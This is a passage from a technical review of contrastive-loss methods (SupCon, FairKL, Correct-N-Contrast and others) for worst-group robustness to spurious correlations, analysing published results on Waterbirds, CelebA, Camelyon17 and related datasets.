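The random starting weights make the result harder to apply to current practice. A network trained from scratch learns all its features from CelebA, so the contrastive loss can influence them from the first step. A pretrained network already has features for hair, faces and much else, and usually needs only a few epochs of fine-tuning. The contrastive loss would then have less time to act and possibly less to correct. But the pretrained networks of Sagawa and colleagues also did badly on CelebA after long training without strong regularisation, so a contrastive loss might help there too, though Kutsuna's experiments did not test this.

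### Unseen hospitals and camera locations

On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, Kutsuna added the contrastive loss to an ordinary classification loss without group weights and trained for 25 epochs. The table gives accuracy on the two hospitals missing from the training data and on new patches from the training hospitals.

| Added to the classification loss | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Training hospitals |
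|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 52.9 ± 6.0 | 99.4 |
| SupCon, cosine | 72.4 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 7.3 | 98.3 |
| SupCon, margin, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 80.2 ± 2.4 | 63.4 ± 7.3 | 97.2 |
| SupCon, margin, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 79.7 ± 1.3 | 53.7 ± 11.9 | 97.2 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 | 60.5 ± 1.6 | 68.1 ± 8.6 | 99.0 |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 80.0 ± 3.1 | 59.9 ± 9.1 | 97.9 |
| RandAugment | 72.7 ± 4.3 | 66.9 ± 2.6 | 98.9 |

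Half the patches show tumours, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and without a regulariser the network did barely better than that on either new hospital. The cosine loss raised accuracy by 17 points on the fourth hospital and by 4 points on the fifth, where the standard error was about as large as the gain. The margin also helped more on the fourth hospital than on the fifth, where its benefit nearly vanished at $\alpha = 0.2$. Strong weight decay matched the margin on the fourth hospital, and weak weight decay had the highest average accuracy on the fifth.

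In *WILDS*, ordinary ERM reached 70.3% on the fifth hospital with a different network, which is higher than every figure in that column. The contrastive loss again improved a baseline that had deteriorated during training. The baseline's accuracy had fallen on the new hospitals, although it stayed high on the training hospitals.

The effect was also incomplete in the embeddings of the training images. With SupCon, patches with the same label moved closer together across hospitals, except for tumour patches from the largest of the three hospitals, which stayed apart. Kutsuna suggests that those tumours may have unusual characteristics. SupCon defined positive pairs by label alone, so it did pull these patches towards tumour patches from the other hospitals, but it failed to merge them.

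The third dataset, iWildCam, contains photographs in 182 classes, taken by automatic wildlife cameras at 323 locations. Neither form of the contrastive loss made a clear difference. On one set of new locations, accuracy was 29.9% with the classification loss alone and 30.8% with either the cosine or the margin form added. On another set, it was 47.3% with the classification loss alone, 47.4% with the cosine form and 48.6% with the margin form, with standard deviations of one to two points.

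On iWildCam, accuracy at new locations did not decline during training, perhaps because the training set already covered many locations. Together with the CelebA curves, this suggests that in these experiments the contrastive loss prevents a late decline in accuracy and has little effect where there is none. If so, early stopping and the contrastive loss are largely substitutes, which is another reason to expect the CelebA gap to shrink with a better choice of checkpoint.

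### Contrastive pretraining before group DRO

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* also compares training with and without a contrastive stage, in a July 2026 experiment on Waterbirds. The method cuts the bird out of each training photograph and uses an image generator to put it in front of four new backgrounds, two of water and two of land. A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet then trains for ten epochs on a contrastive loss with cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.2, where the positives are two versions of the same bird on different generated backgrounds. It then trains for six epochs on classification, the first two with equal group weights and the last four with group DRO.

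The full method reached 92.5% accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. Removing the contrastive stage but keeping the generated images reduced worst-group accuracy to 89.6% and average accuracy from 95.4% to 93.9%.

Unlike in Kutsuna's design, the contrastive loss here comes before group DRO, so it can't act as a regulariser while the group weights are changing. It also ignores the labels. A gull's only positive is the same gull in front of another background, and every other bird in the batch is a negative, including other gulls. Because the background is almost the only difference within a positive pair, these pairs train the network to ignore the background much more directly than SupCon does. SupCon pulls the whole class together, and most of its positives share a background in a random batch.

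The gain of 2.9 points is also less impressive when compared with the result for plain group DRO in the same work. Plain group DRO, which uses no generated images, has a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The full method is only 0.9 points higher, and the version without the contrastive stage is 2.0 points lower. The contrastive stage may therefore have partly made up for harm done by the generated images.

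Wrong group labels are one possible cause of such harm. The method is supposed to group each generated image by its new background, which would give about 2,200 waterbirds on land. The published count is 280, exactly five times the original 56, as if every generated image had kept the group of its source photograph. If training used those groups, group DRO would have treated many waterbirds on land as waterbirds on water. But the published count may just be an error in the table.

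Two other parts of the method mattered more than the contrastive stage. Worst-group accuracy fell to 87.7% without the first two epochs of equal weights, and to 85.8% when all layers had the same learning rate. On two other datasets, MetaShift and NICO++, the full method beat group DRO by 14.6 and 11.3 points, but there are no results without the contrastive stage on either, so the generated images could account for most of the gain.

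### Less direct tests

Other recent comparisons address nearly the same question but do not isolate the contrastive term's effect on a trained network. *SpurCon* compares a contrastive head with a group-weighted classifier, but keeps the image encoder frozen. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* adds its penalty on embeddings to a worst-group loss, but takes its group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues rather than from new runs without the penalty. It did make such runs on Colored MNIST, where the penalty's lead was only half a point.

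Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested simple penalties on embeddings without group weights. Both used LeNet, a network with about 62,000 parameters. They placed handwritten digits on small colour photographs, gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, and tested on backgrounds the network had not seen. Because the digits shared no backgrounds, there were no minority examples contradicting the spurious correlation that reweighting could have emphasised.

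Bakker (2026), in *Evaluation of Similarity Loss on Out of Distribution generalization of Neural Networks*, penalised the squared distance between each embedding and the average embedding for its digit. Over five runs, coefficients between 0.25 and 0.75 made no significant difference to accuracy on new backgrounds, and extreme settings lowered it. Without the classification loss, accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance. The embeddings had started out almost identical, which already satisfied the penalty. Five runs of a very small network could easily miss a modest gain, so this is weak evidence that the penalty is useless, though it gives no reason to think it helps.

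Cazacu (2026), in *Impact of Dissimilarity Loss on Out of Distribution Generalization*, did the reverse by penalising the average cosine similarity between embeddings of images with the same digit and background, which pushed those embeddings apart. The experiment was larger, with 700 runs and between 1 and 64 backgrounds per digit. The penalty substantially raised accuracy on new backgrounds when each digit had an intermediate number of backgrounds. With only one or two per digit, the benefit was small because the background predicted the digit too well, and with more than 32, the penalty was slightly harmful. Larger coefficients also left more runs stuck near chance accuracy.

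When Cazacu applied the same cosine penalty to all pairs with the same digit, regardless of their backgrounds, accuracy on new backgrounds dropped severely. The two versions used the same similarity measure and coefficient and differed only in the choice of pairs.

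## Why pulling all same-label examples together can fail

SupCon selects pairs by label alone, as did the version of Cazacu's penalty that lowered accuracy. When the background almost always matches the label, a network can satisfy most of those pairs by grouping images by background, so the loss can fall a long way before the network has learned anything about birds.

### A two-feature example

Imagine a training set with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. Each image has just two features, the bird and the background, and they match in 95% of images. As on Waterbirds, 9.5% of same-label pairs then have different backgrounds, and 9.5% of different-label pairs share one. Now suppose that a network ignores the bird and puts all water backgrounds at one point and all land backgrounds at another:

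| Pair | Share | SupCon favours | Background grouping puts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, same background | 90.5% of positives | together | together |
| Same label, different background | 9.5% of positives | together | apart |
| Different label, different background | 90.5% of negatives | apart | apart |
| Different label, same background | 9.5% of negatives | apart | together |

To see what this does to the loss, let $s$ be the cosine between the two points, $u = (1-s)/\tau$, and $n$ the number of other images in a large batch. The average SupCon loss is then

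$$\log n + \log\frac{1+e^{-u}}{2} + 0.095\,u.$$

A network that has learned nothing has $u = 0$ and a loss of $\log n$. At $\tau = 0.5$, grouping images by background lowers the loss by up to 0.38, with the two points about 97° apart. Grouping by bird lowers it by up to 0.68, because all positives then coincide and the last term disappears. Grouping by background alone therefore gives 56% of the possible reduction. If bird and background match in 99.5% of images, this share rises to 94%.

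Grouping images by bird still gives a lower loss than grouping them by background, so if both features were equally easy to learn, the network should end up using the bird. But if the background is easier, the network will probably learn it first. Grouping by background is then wrong only for pairs that include one of the 5% of images that break the pattern. A large network can remove the remaining loss by memorising where to put those few images, and still embed new ones by background.

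When the groups are balanced, half of the positives have a different background, so 0.5 replaces 0.095 in the formula. The loss is then lowest at $u = 0$, so grouping by background no longer lowers it.

### Label-only pairs on Waterbirds and CelebA

Zhang and colleagues trained a label-only version of SupCon on Waterbirds, and it behaved much as the example predicts. Its average accuracy was 96.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 62.3%, about the same as ERM's 62.6%. Its embeddings carried more information about the background than about the bird, with an estimated mutual information of 0.48 for the background and 0.36 for the label.

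On CelebA, the same loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 47.7% for ERM. The two-feature example suggests one reason for the difference. Gender is a much poorer shortcut for SupCon on CelebA than the background is on Waterbirds, because nearly half of the non-blond people are men. Only about 48% of different-label pairs differ in gender, and only half of the pairs within the "not blond" class share a gender, so a network that grouped faces by gender would still have much of the loss left to reduce.

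Another possible explanation for the gain on blond men is that the model simply predicted "blond" more often, which would help them without making the embeddings any less sensitive to gender. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.4%, as one would expect in that case. Each batch contains an anchor, some images with its label and some with the other label, so blond people appear more often in the batches than in the training set, and this could have shifted the predictions. The embeddings still carried more information about gender (0.32) than about hair colour (0.23). The 14-point gain is useful, but it leaves accuracy on the worst group far below the 88.9% that group DRO reached in the same experiments.

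### SupCon as a detector of spurious attributes

In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this weakness to build a helper model from SupCon that groups images by their spurious attribute. They first tracked the cosine similarities of pairs under the ordinary loss on three datasets. One had coloured digits, and another had small photographs in which each kind of object usually had its own type of image damage (most dogs were blurred, for example). The third had portraits labelled by age, with gender as the spurious attribute.

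Early in training, the embeddings clustered by the spurious attribute. As training continued, same-label images with different attributes moved closer together, and different-label images with the same attribute moved apart. SupCon thus began to correct itself, at least for the images in the dataset, which made it an unreliable helper. Hwang and colleagues therefore changed the loss to keep the early clustering:

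$$L_{\text{GSC},i} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)} \hat\pi_{ik}^{\,q}\,\log \pi_{ik}.$$

Here $\pi_{ik}$ is, as before, example $k$'s share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch. The factor $\hat\pi_{ik}^{\,q}$ is that share raised to a power $q$, so positives that are already close to the anchor count for more. The training code treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradient.

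In the four-example batch from the section on combining the losses, the anchor was a waterbird on water. Under ordinary SupCon, the waterbird on land attracted the anchor with a strength of 0.32, and the other waterbird on water weakly repelled it. With $q = 1$, the attraction from the waterbird on land falls to 0.023, and the other waterbird on water now attracts the anchor with a strength of 0.035. This removes the emphasis on distant positives, which was SupCon's main protection against relying on the background.

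Hwang and colleagues checked the helper by fitting a linear classifier to its embeddings. When 0.5% of images broke the pattern, the classifier identified the spurious attribute with 95.5% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, compared with 77% to 79% for the helpers of two earlier methods. On the portraits its accuracy was only 59.1%, not much better than guessing between two genders. The full method then trains a second model on blends of images that have the same label but dissimilar helper embeddings, or different labels but similar embeddings. Even with this weak helper, accuracy on the portraits rose from 56.2% to 71.6%.

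Hwang and colleagues caution that the spurious attribute is easy to learn in their datasets by design, but may not be in real data. If early clustering does occur in pretrained networks, early stopping could be a problem for the combined objective. It is one of the most effective regularisers for group DRO, but it would end training while SupCon's embeddings might still reflect the background.

### Digits that never share a background

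Bakker's thesis found no significant effect from a squared-distance penalty on same-label pairs. Its training data were a version of the two-feature example without exceptions, because no digit ever appeared on another digit's background. A network that recognised every background and ignored the digits could classify all the training images correctly, and it could bring the penalty to zero by mapping all of a digit's backgrounds to one point. Neither the classification loss nor the penalty favoured the digit's shape over its backgrounds, though a few strokes may be easier to learn than a long list of photographs.

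The null result is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it is weak evidence about data in which some examples break the pattern. Training for 100 epochs instead of 10 also made no significant difference.

Bakker also proves that penalising distances to a digit's mean embedding is equivalent to pulling all pairs together. For a digit with $T$ images in the batch,

$$\sum_{i,j}\|z_i - z_j\|^2 = 2T\sum_i \|z_i - \bar z\|^2,$$

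where $\bar z$ is the mean. The pairs on the left include images with the same background, and Bakker suspects that pulling these together makes the network rely on the background more. The suggested remedy is to pull together only images with the same digit and different backgrounds. That might help in general, but on this dataset the network could still satisfy every such pair by memorising which backgrounds belong to which digit.

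### When the margin is satisfied and the bias remains

A more general account of the failure comes from Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They start from the requirement that every positive should be more similar to the anchor than every negative, by a margin $\varepsilon$. If $s_i^+$ and $s_j^-$ are the similarities to positive $i$ and negative $j$, the condition is

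$$s_j^- - s_i^+ \le -\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } i, j.$$

Replacing the largest violation with a smooth approximation gives a loss that they call ε-SupInfoNCE:

$$-\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(s_i^+)}{\exp(s_i^+ - \varepsilon) + \sum_j \exp(s_j^-)}.$$

The condition does not mention the background, and embeddings can meet it while still reflecting the background. Suppose that a waterbird on water has these cosines to other images:

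- 0.9 to a waterbird on water
- 0.5 to a waterbird on land
- 0.3 to a landbird on water
- −0.5 to a landbird on land

With a margin of 0.1, every condition holds. Yet within each class, images with the anchor's background are closer to the anchor than the others are, which is how Barbano and colleagues define bias in a set of embeddings. The cosines for the waterbird on land and the landbird on water differ by only 0.2, so a new waterbird on land that the network embeds slightly less well could end up farther from the anchor than a landbird on water.

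Because SupCon's denominator also includes the other positives, the loss can reach its minimum only if all positives are equally similar to the anchor. This would rule out similarities of 0.9 for some positives and 0.5 for others, so in theory SupCon should resist bias better than ε-SupInfoNCE. Barbano and colleagues argue that it may do worse in practice, because training will mostly align the positives that share the anchor's background, which is easier. The gradient formula only partly supports this argument, because each distant positive pulls harder than a close one. But when one image in a thousand breaks the pattern, most batches have very few distant positives.

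The table shows test accuracy in per cent for both losses on Biased-MNIST, which has ten digits and ten background colours. Each digit has its own colour in most training images, but the colours in the test set are random. The columns give the probability that a training image has its digit's colour.

| Loss | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.8 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 11.8 |
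| SupCon with margin | 91.1 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 24.4 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 91.2 | 83.7 | 73.9 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy + FairKL | 95.9 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 79.9 |
| SupCon with margin + FairKL | 96.7 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE + FairKL | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 90.5 |

Both label-only contrastive losses beat cross-entropy, by up to 21 points, so contrasting by label can help. But the cross-entropy figures come from another group's runs, which makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. The two contrastive losses differ clearly only at 99.9%, where ε-SupInfoNCE is ahead by about nine points and each loss has a standard deviation of more than three points. This difference is consistent with the argument about SupCon's extra condition, but it appears in only one setting.

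A margin does not specifically target the images that break the spurious correlation. In the four-example batch, subtracting 1 from the positive's exponent in the denominator of ε-SupInfoNCE strengthens the loss's pull on the waterbird on water by 68% and on the waterbird on land by 28%. The t-vMF margin also acted mainly on close positives.

FairKL, the penalty in the lower half of the table, does use the spurious attribute, which someone must either label or estimate. It compares two sets of distances from the anchor, those to positives with the anchor's attribute and those to positives without it. Let the sets have standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_{b'}$, and means that differ by $d$. If both are roughly normal, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

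$$\log\frac{\sigma_{b'}}{\sigma_b} + \frac{\sigma_b^2 + d^2}{2\sigma_{b'}^2} - \frac12.$$

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.2 is 4.5. If the means are equal but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.65, whereas a penalty on the means alone would be zero. The earlier method EnD constrains only the means, and reached 59.5% in the hardest setting. The same comparison applies to negatives.

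FairKL raised accuracy far more than the choice of contrastive loss did. In the hardest setting, adding FairKL to plain cross-entropy raised accuracy from 11.8% to 79.9%, and switching to ε-SupInfoNCE added another 10.6 points. At 99%, the switch added about two points. A contrastive loss therefore seems to help most once something else has trained the network to ignore certain differences. The gains were smaller on photographs. In a nine-class version of ImageNet, where texture is the spurious attribute and a separate network estimated it, accuracy on a texture-balanced test rose from 92.7% with ordinary training to 94.8%.

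### Class collapse in training and at test time

FairKL allows images of the same class to have different embeddings, provided that the distances do not depend on the background. SupCon reaches its minimum only with class collapse, where all examples of a class share one embedding. Collapse on the training set seems ideal for the worst group because, if waterbirds on land and on water have the same embedding, any classifier gives them the same prediction and loss, leaving no difference for group weights to correct.

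Even when the embeddings of training images collapse by class, those of new images need not. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, study this in a linear model. Each input is the sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, one of several irrelevant features, and noise. The loss is a simplified relative of SupCon, with squared dot products instead of exponentials. They prove that every minimiser of this loss collapses the classes on the training set. With enough input dimensions, however, some minimisers still respond so strongly to the subclass feature that a linear classifier could identify a new example's subclass almost perfectly from its embedding.

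The model can use the noise in each training example to cancel the difference between subclasses. A new example has different noise, so the difference reappears. Similarly, a network could memorise where to embed the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still misplace a new one.

Among all the minimisers, the one with the smallest parameters (by total squared size) ignores the subclass feature, so it collapses the classes on new data too. This helps if the subclass is the background. But the theorem assumes balanced data, in which every combination of class and subclass is equally common. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had earlier analysed overparameterised models on data where the spurious feature matched the label in almost every example, and there the same preference for small parameters favoured solutions that use the background. Their analysis concerned a classification loss,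 and nobody seems to have proved a counterpart for SupCon, though the two-feature example makes one plausible.

Xue and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network with the actual SupCon loss on CIFAR-100, using only its 20 broad categories as labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings to predict the 100 finer classes. Its test accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low value as the network lost the finer distinctions it had learned, while accuracy on the broad categories never fell. The short fine-tuning runs usual for pretrained networks may therefore end well before SupCon removes differences within a class, including differences in background.

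### Feature suppression

Contrastive learning without labels can also fail through feature suppression, where the model learns an easy feature unrelated to the class instead of the relevant one. Xue and colleagues prove that this can happen in their linear model when the embedding has too few dimensions. The smallest minimiser then keeps the features that vary most across examples and drops the others, even if one of those determines the class. They prove a similar result for embeddings of any size when the random alterations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact.

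One experiment added random bits to CIFAR-10 images as an irrelevant feature that made the images easy to tell apart. Increasing the network's width setting from 4 to 128, which also widened the embedding, raised class accuracy from 86.7% to 97.7%. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a random bit, accuracy on the broad categories was 52.3% for contrastive learning without labels, 61.1% for SupCon, and 63.9% for a weighted sum of the two losses.

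The proofs cover only the loss without labels on balanced data, so they do not prove that SupCon suppresses the bird in Waterbirds. Without labels, the model learns the irrelevant feature over the relevant one because the irrelevant feature distinguishes individual images, whereas if SupCon favours the background on correlated data, it does so because the background distinguishes the classes.

### What collapse can erase

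Class collapse has a cost when the differences within a class are useful. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Details Matter*, give the example of a "cat" label that covers sleeping, jumping and swatting cats, some of them rare. If all cats have the same embedding, nobody can use the embeddings to find the rare kinds. They add a second term to a variant of SupCon,

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \alpha L_{\text{attract}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{repel}},$$

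where $L_{\text{attract}}$ pulls each class together and away from the others. The term $L_{\text{repel}}$ keeps two altered copies of the same image close while pushing different images of the same class apart. Both terms use only the ordinary labels.

To test worst-group accuracy, they trained a network with one of the losses, clustered its embeddings, and ran group DRO with the clusters as groups, as GEORGE does. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA. For ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images, it gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones.

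| First-stage loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (GEORGE) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 92.0 |
| SupCon | 86.5 | 66.1 | 93.3 |
| Spread-out loss | 89.0 | 67.8 | 92.6 |

The spread-out loss beat SupCon by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 on CelebA but was slightly worse on ISIC. On Waterbirds, it beat GEORGE by only 0.6 points. More importantly for the combined objective, the contrastive loss is used here to find groups and does not regularise group DRO, so class collapse does no harm in this procedure when group labels are already available.

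*Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu et al., 2022) shows that spreading out a class's embeddings is not enough to preserve its subgroups. If a network is flexible enough to map any image to any point, swapping the embeddings of two waterbirds, along with those of their altered copies, doesn't change the spread-out loss. Waterbirds on land could therefore be grouped together or scattered among the other waterbirds with the same loss. To favour grouping, Chen and colleagues attach the embedding from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input and so has to keep details such as the background.

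With the autoencoder, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.4%, slightly above the 88.9% that group DRO reached with the true groups. The reported scores don't support the explanation that better clusters caused this gain. Chen and colleagues measure how well the clusters match the true groups with an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match. On CelebA it was 24.8, the same score that Fu and colleagues had reported for the spread-out loss without an autoencoder, when worst-group accuracy was 67.8%. Chen and colleagues note that recovering the groups better does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

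### Minority collapse between classes

A different kind of collapse can merge whole classes. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (May 2026) analysed a dataset with one large class and at least two small classes of equal size, treating the embeddings as free variables of length at most 1. At the minimum of the loss, examples of the same class still coincide, but once the large class exceeds a certain share of the data, all the small classes share a single point opposite the large one. For the standard contrastive loss, a share of about 93% is enough when negatives come from the whole dataset, and about 94% when they come only from other classes. These shares are enough for any number of small classes and negatives, and merging may begin below them.

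This result does not apply to the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, because the theorem is about class sizes and the 95% describes the mix of backgrounds within each class. Waterbirds and CelebA also have only two classes each, so neither has two small classes that could merge. On a dataset with many classes, merging could lower the accuracy of a rare class independently of any spurious attribute, and a worst-group score would not show which of the two caused the drop.

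The merging also depends on the form of the embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best arrangement puts all classes at right angles to one another, whatever their sizes, if the embeddings have no negative entries and at least as many dimensions as there are classes. A network that ends by setting negative numbers to zero meets the first condition.

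## Pulling together examples from different groups

A contrastive loss can avoid grouping images by background if it pulls together only images that have the same label but different backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues' Correct-N-Contrast does this without background labels for the training set. Methods that have those labels can choose the pairs directly or compare the mean embeddings of whole groups.

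### Correct-N-Contrast step by step

The method trains two networks. The first is an ERM model, which tends to predict "waterbird" whenever it detects water, so its predictions act as guesses about the background. This works only if the model makes mistakes on its training set. A model that fitted every label would predict "waterbird" for every waterbird, so its predictions would add nothing to the labels. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with strong weight decay or very short training. They train several such models and keep the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, to select for reliance on the background.

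They found that guesses based on the ERM model's embeddings were better than its final predictions. They compress the embeddings to two dimensions, divide them into as many clusters as there are classes, and name each cluster after a class so that the names match the training labels as often as possible. They then use each image's cluster name as its prediction.

The second network has the same architecture and trains on batches built around an anchor. For a waterbird on water, the roles are:

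| Role | Label | ERM prediction | Usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird on water |
| Positive | waterbird | landbird | waterbird on land |
| Negative | landbird | waterbird | landbird on water |

When the anchor is a waterbird on water, landbirds on land never serve as negatives, because the network could separate them from the anchor using the background alone. Each batch also contains the reverse comparison, where a second anchor is a waterbird on land, its positives are waterbirds on water, and its negatives are landbirds on land.

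The second network minimises the SupCon loss over these positives and negatives, weighted by $\lambda$, plus the average cross-entropy over all images in the batch, weighted by $1-\lambda$. The main experiments use a temperature of 0.05 or 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.75$, which gives the contrastive loss three times the weight of the cross-entropy. Kutsuna found a temperature of 0.1 harmful, but most of the positives there came from the anchor's own group or repeated the same few men. Zhang and colleagues did not try a higher temperature, so it is unclear whether a low one suits cross-group pairs better.

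These batches also change the classification loss. On Waterbirds, a batch has 68 images: 17 on each side of the positive pairs and 17 negatives for each of the two anchors. If the guesses about the background are right, each of the four groups has 17 images, so the cross-entropy weights the groups equally even though its formula contains no group weights. Correct-N-Contrast is therefore, in effect, group reweighting plus a contrastive loss on cross-group pairs, and its gain over ERM includes the effects of both.

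The reweighting alone could account for much of that gain. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by sampling the true groups equally, with no contrastive loss, while Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.5% with inferred groups. Predictive Group Invariance (PGI) penalises differences between the class probabilities a network predicts for same-label examples from different inferred groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 51.0% with ordinary batches to 79.5% when Zhang and colleagues built its batches as they did for Correct-N-Contrast. The remaining nine-point difference between PGI and Correct-N-Contrast may come from the contrastive loss, though the two methods also infer the groups differently.

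### The alignment loss and its theorem

The case for cross-group pairs rests partly on a theorem about the alignment loss. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ with the same label, this is the average distance between their embeddings,

$$\hat L_{\text{align}}(g,g') = \frac{1}{n_g\, n_{g'}}\sum_{x\in g}\;\sum_{x'\in g'}\|h(x)-h(x')\|,$$

where $h(x)$ is the input to the final classification layer. If a class has more than two groups, its alignment loss $\hat L_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest value over all pairs of groups. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every class $y$ then satisfies

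$$L_{\text{wg}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\hat L_{\text{align}}(y) + \max_{g}\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss within the class. On the right, $B$ bounds how much the final layer can stretch a vector, $C_1$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the layer's outputs, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $|G_y|$ is the number of groups in the class.

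The proof starts with the difference between two groups' average training losses, which equals the average difference in loss over all cross-group pairs. For one pair, the losses differ by at most $C_1$ times the distance between the final layer's outputs, which is at most $B$ times the distance between the embeddings. Averaging over the pairs gives the bound $B C_1 \hat L_{\text{align}}$. To extend this from the training examples to the whole population, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a group's average loss on $n_g$ examples is likely to be from its true average. Adding this error for both groups gives the square-root term. Finally, the class's average loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst group's loss cannot exceed it by more than the largest difference between two groups.

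The sampling term is large for small groups. With 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta = 0.05$, it equals $0.73\,C_2$, so even with perfect alignment the bound would still allow a gap of up to 73% of the largest possible loss. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, it is $0.15\,C_2$. The theorem also assumes a loss with a finite maximum, which cross-entropy does not have unless it is capped.

A low gap does not imply a low loss. If a network gives every image the same embedding, the alignment loss is zero and all groups of a class do equally badly. A corollary adds the average loss over all the data, $L_{\text{avg}}$:

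$$L_{\text{wg}} \le \frac{L_{\text{avg}}}{\min_y q_y} + B\,C_1 \max_y \hat L_{\text{align}}(y) + \text{sampling term},$$

where $q_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the data. Blond people make up 15% of CelebA, so the average loss enters with a factor of 6.7. The classification loss in the training objective has to keep this first term small.

Another weakness is the use of Hoeffding's inequality, which requires that the network not depend on the examples being averaged. Training fits the network to those examples, so memorisation can make the alignment loss misleadingly low. The argument still holds for images kept out of training, and Zhang and colleagues compute their reported alignment losses on the test set.

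The alignment loss also depends on scale. Halving every embedding and doubling the final layer's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but halves the alignment loss. The product $B\hat L_{\text{align}}$ stays the same, so comparing two networks by alignment loss alone can be misleading.

In the experiments, alignment and accuracy are related, but only loosely. As the correlation in Colored MNIST became stronger, the ERM model's alignment loss rose and its worst-group accuracy fell. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss itself, the alignment loss on Waterbirds fell from 0.60 to 0.22 without improving the model. The published table puts average accuracy below worst-group accuracy for this variant, which is impossible, so the two columns are probably swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, compared with 88.5%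 and 88.8% for the contrastive version. This reading also agrees with the accompanying text, which describes the contrastive version as better on both measures.

The estimated mutual information between embeddings and background was 0.33 with the alignment loss and 0.002 with the contrastive loss. The alignment loss has no negatives, so it does not separate a waterbird on water from a landbird on water. The lower estimate may partly reflect shorter embeddings.

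### Results against ERM, JTT and group DRO

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. JTT is the method that repeats the examples an ERM model got wrong.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 (20.1) | 62.6 (97.3) | 47.7 (94.9) | 58.6 (92.1) |
| JTT | 74.5 (90.2) | 83.8 (89.3) | 81.5 (88.1) | 69.3 (91.1) |
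| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4 (90.9) | 88.5 (90.9) | 88.8 (89.9) | 68.9 (81.7) |
| Group DRO, true groups | 78.5 (90.6) | 89.9 (92.0) | 88.9 (93.9) | 69.8 (89.0) |

Correct-N-Contrast beat JTT by 3.6 points on average and came within 0.9 points of group DRO, which used the true group labels. Most of the lead over JTT comes from Waterbirds and CelebA.

On CivilComments, the worst-group score was slightly below JTT's, and average accuracy was 9.4 points lower than JTT's and 10.4 lower than ERM's. One plausible cause is that the batches contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, while toxic comments are rare in the data. A model trained on such batches may label too many harmless comments as toxic. However, Group DRO lost only 3.1 points of average accuracy, so balancing need not reduce accuracy this much. The evidence is also limited, because Zhang and colleagues state that they ran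 the experiment on this dataset once, although their table gives a standard deviation for it.

Newer methods that train without group labels have overtaken Correct-N-Contrast on Waterbirds. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which keeps an ERM network frozen, uses other pretrained networks to help guess which examples break the pattern, and retrains only the final layer. CHORD reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. Its 0.3-point lead on CelebA is too small to mean much. Its lead on Waterbirds may come partly from the data, because CHORD retrains the final layer on the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues used validation group labels to choose their Correct-N-Contrast models, a requirement that Li and colleagues omit from their comparison table.

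CHORD also needs far less computation. Once the embeddings are stored, it takes 14 seconds on CelebA, while the second stage of Correct-N-Contrast takes 32 hours, though on different hardware. Contrastive adapters, which train a small module on a frozen network, also avoid much of that computation.

### Which pairs matter

Zhang and colleagues tested two partial sampling rules that keep the cross-group positives but relax the criteria for negatives. The first takes negatives from any other class, regardless of their ERM prediction. The second takes as negatives any images with the same ERM prediction as the anchor, regardless of their label.

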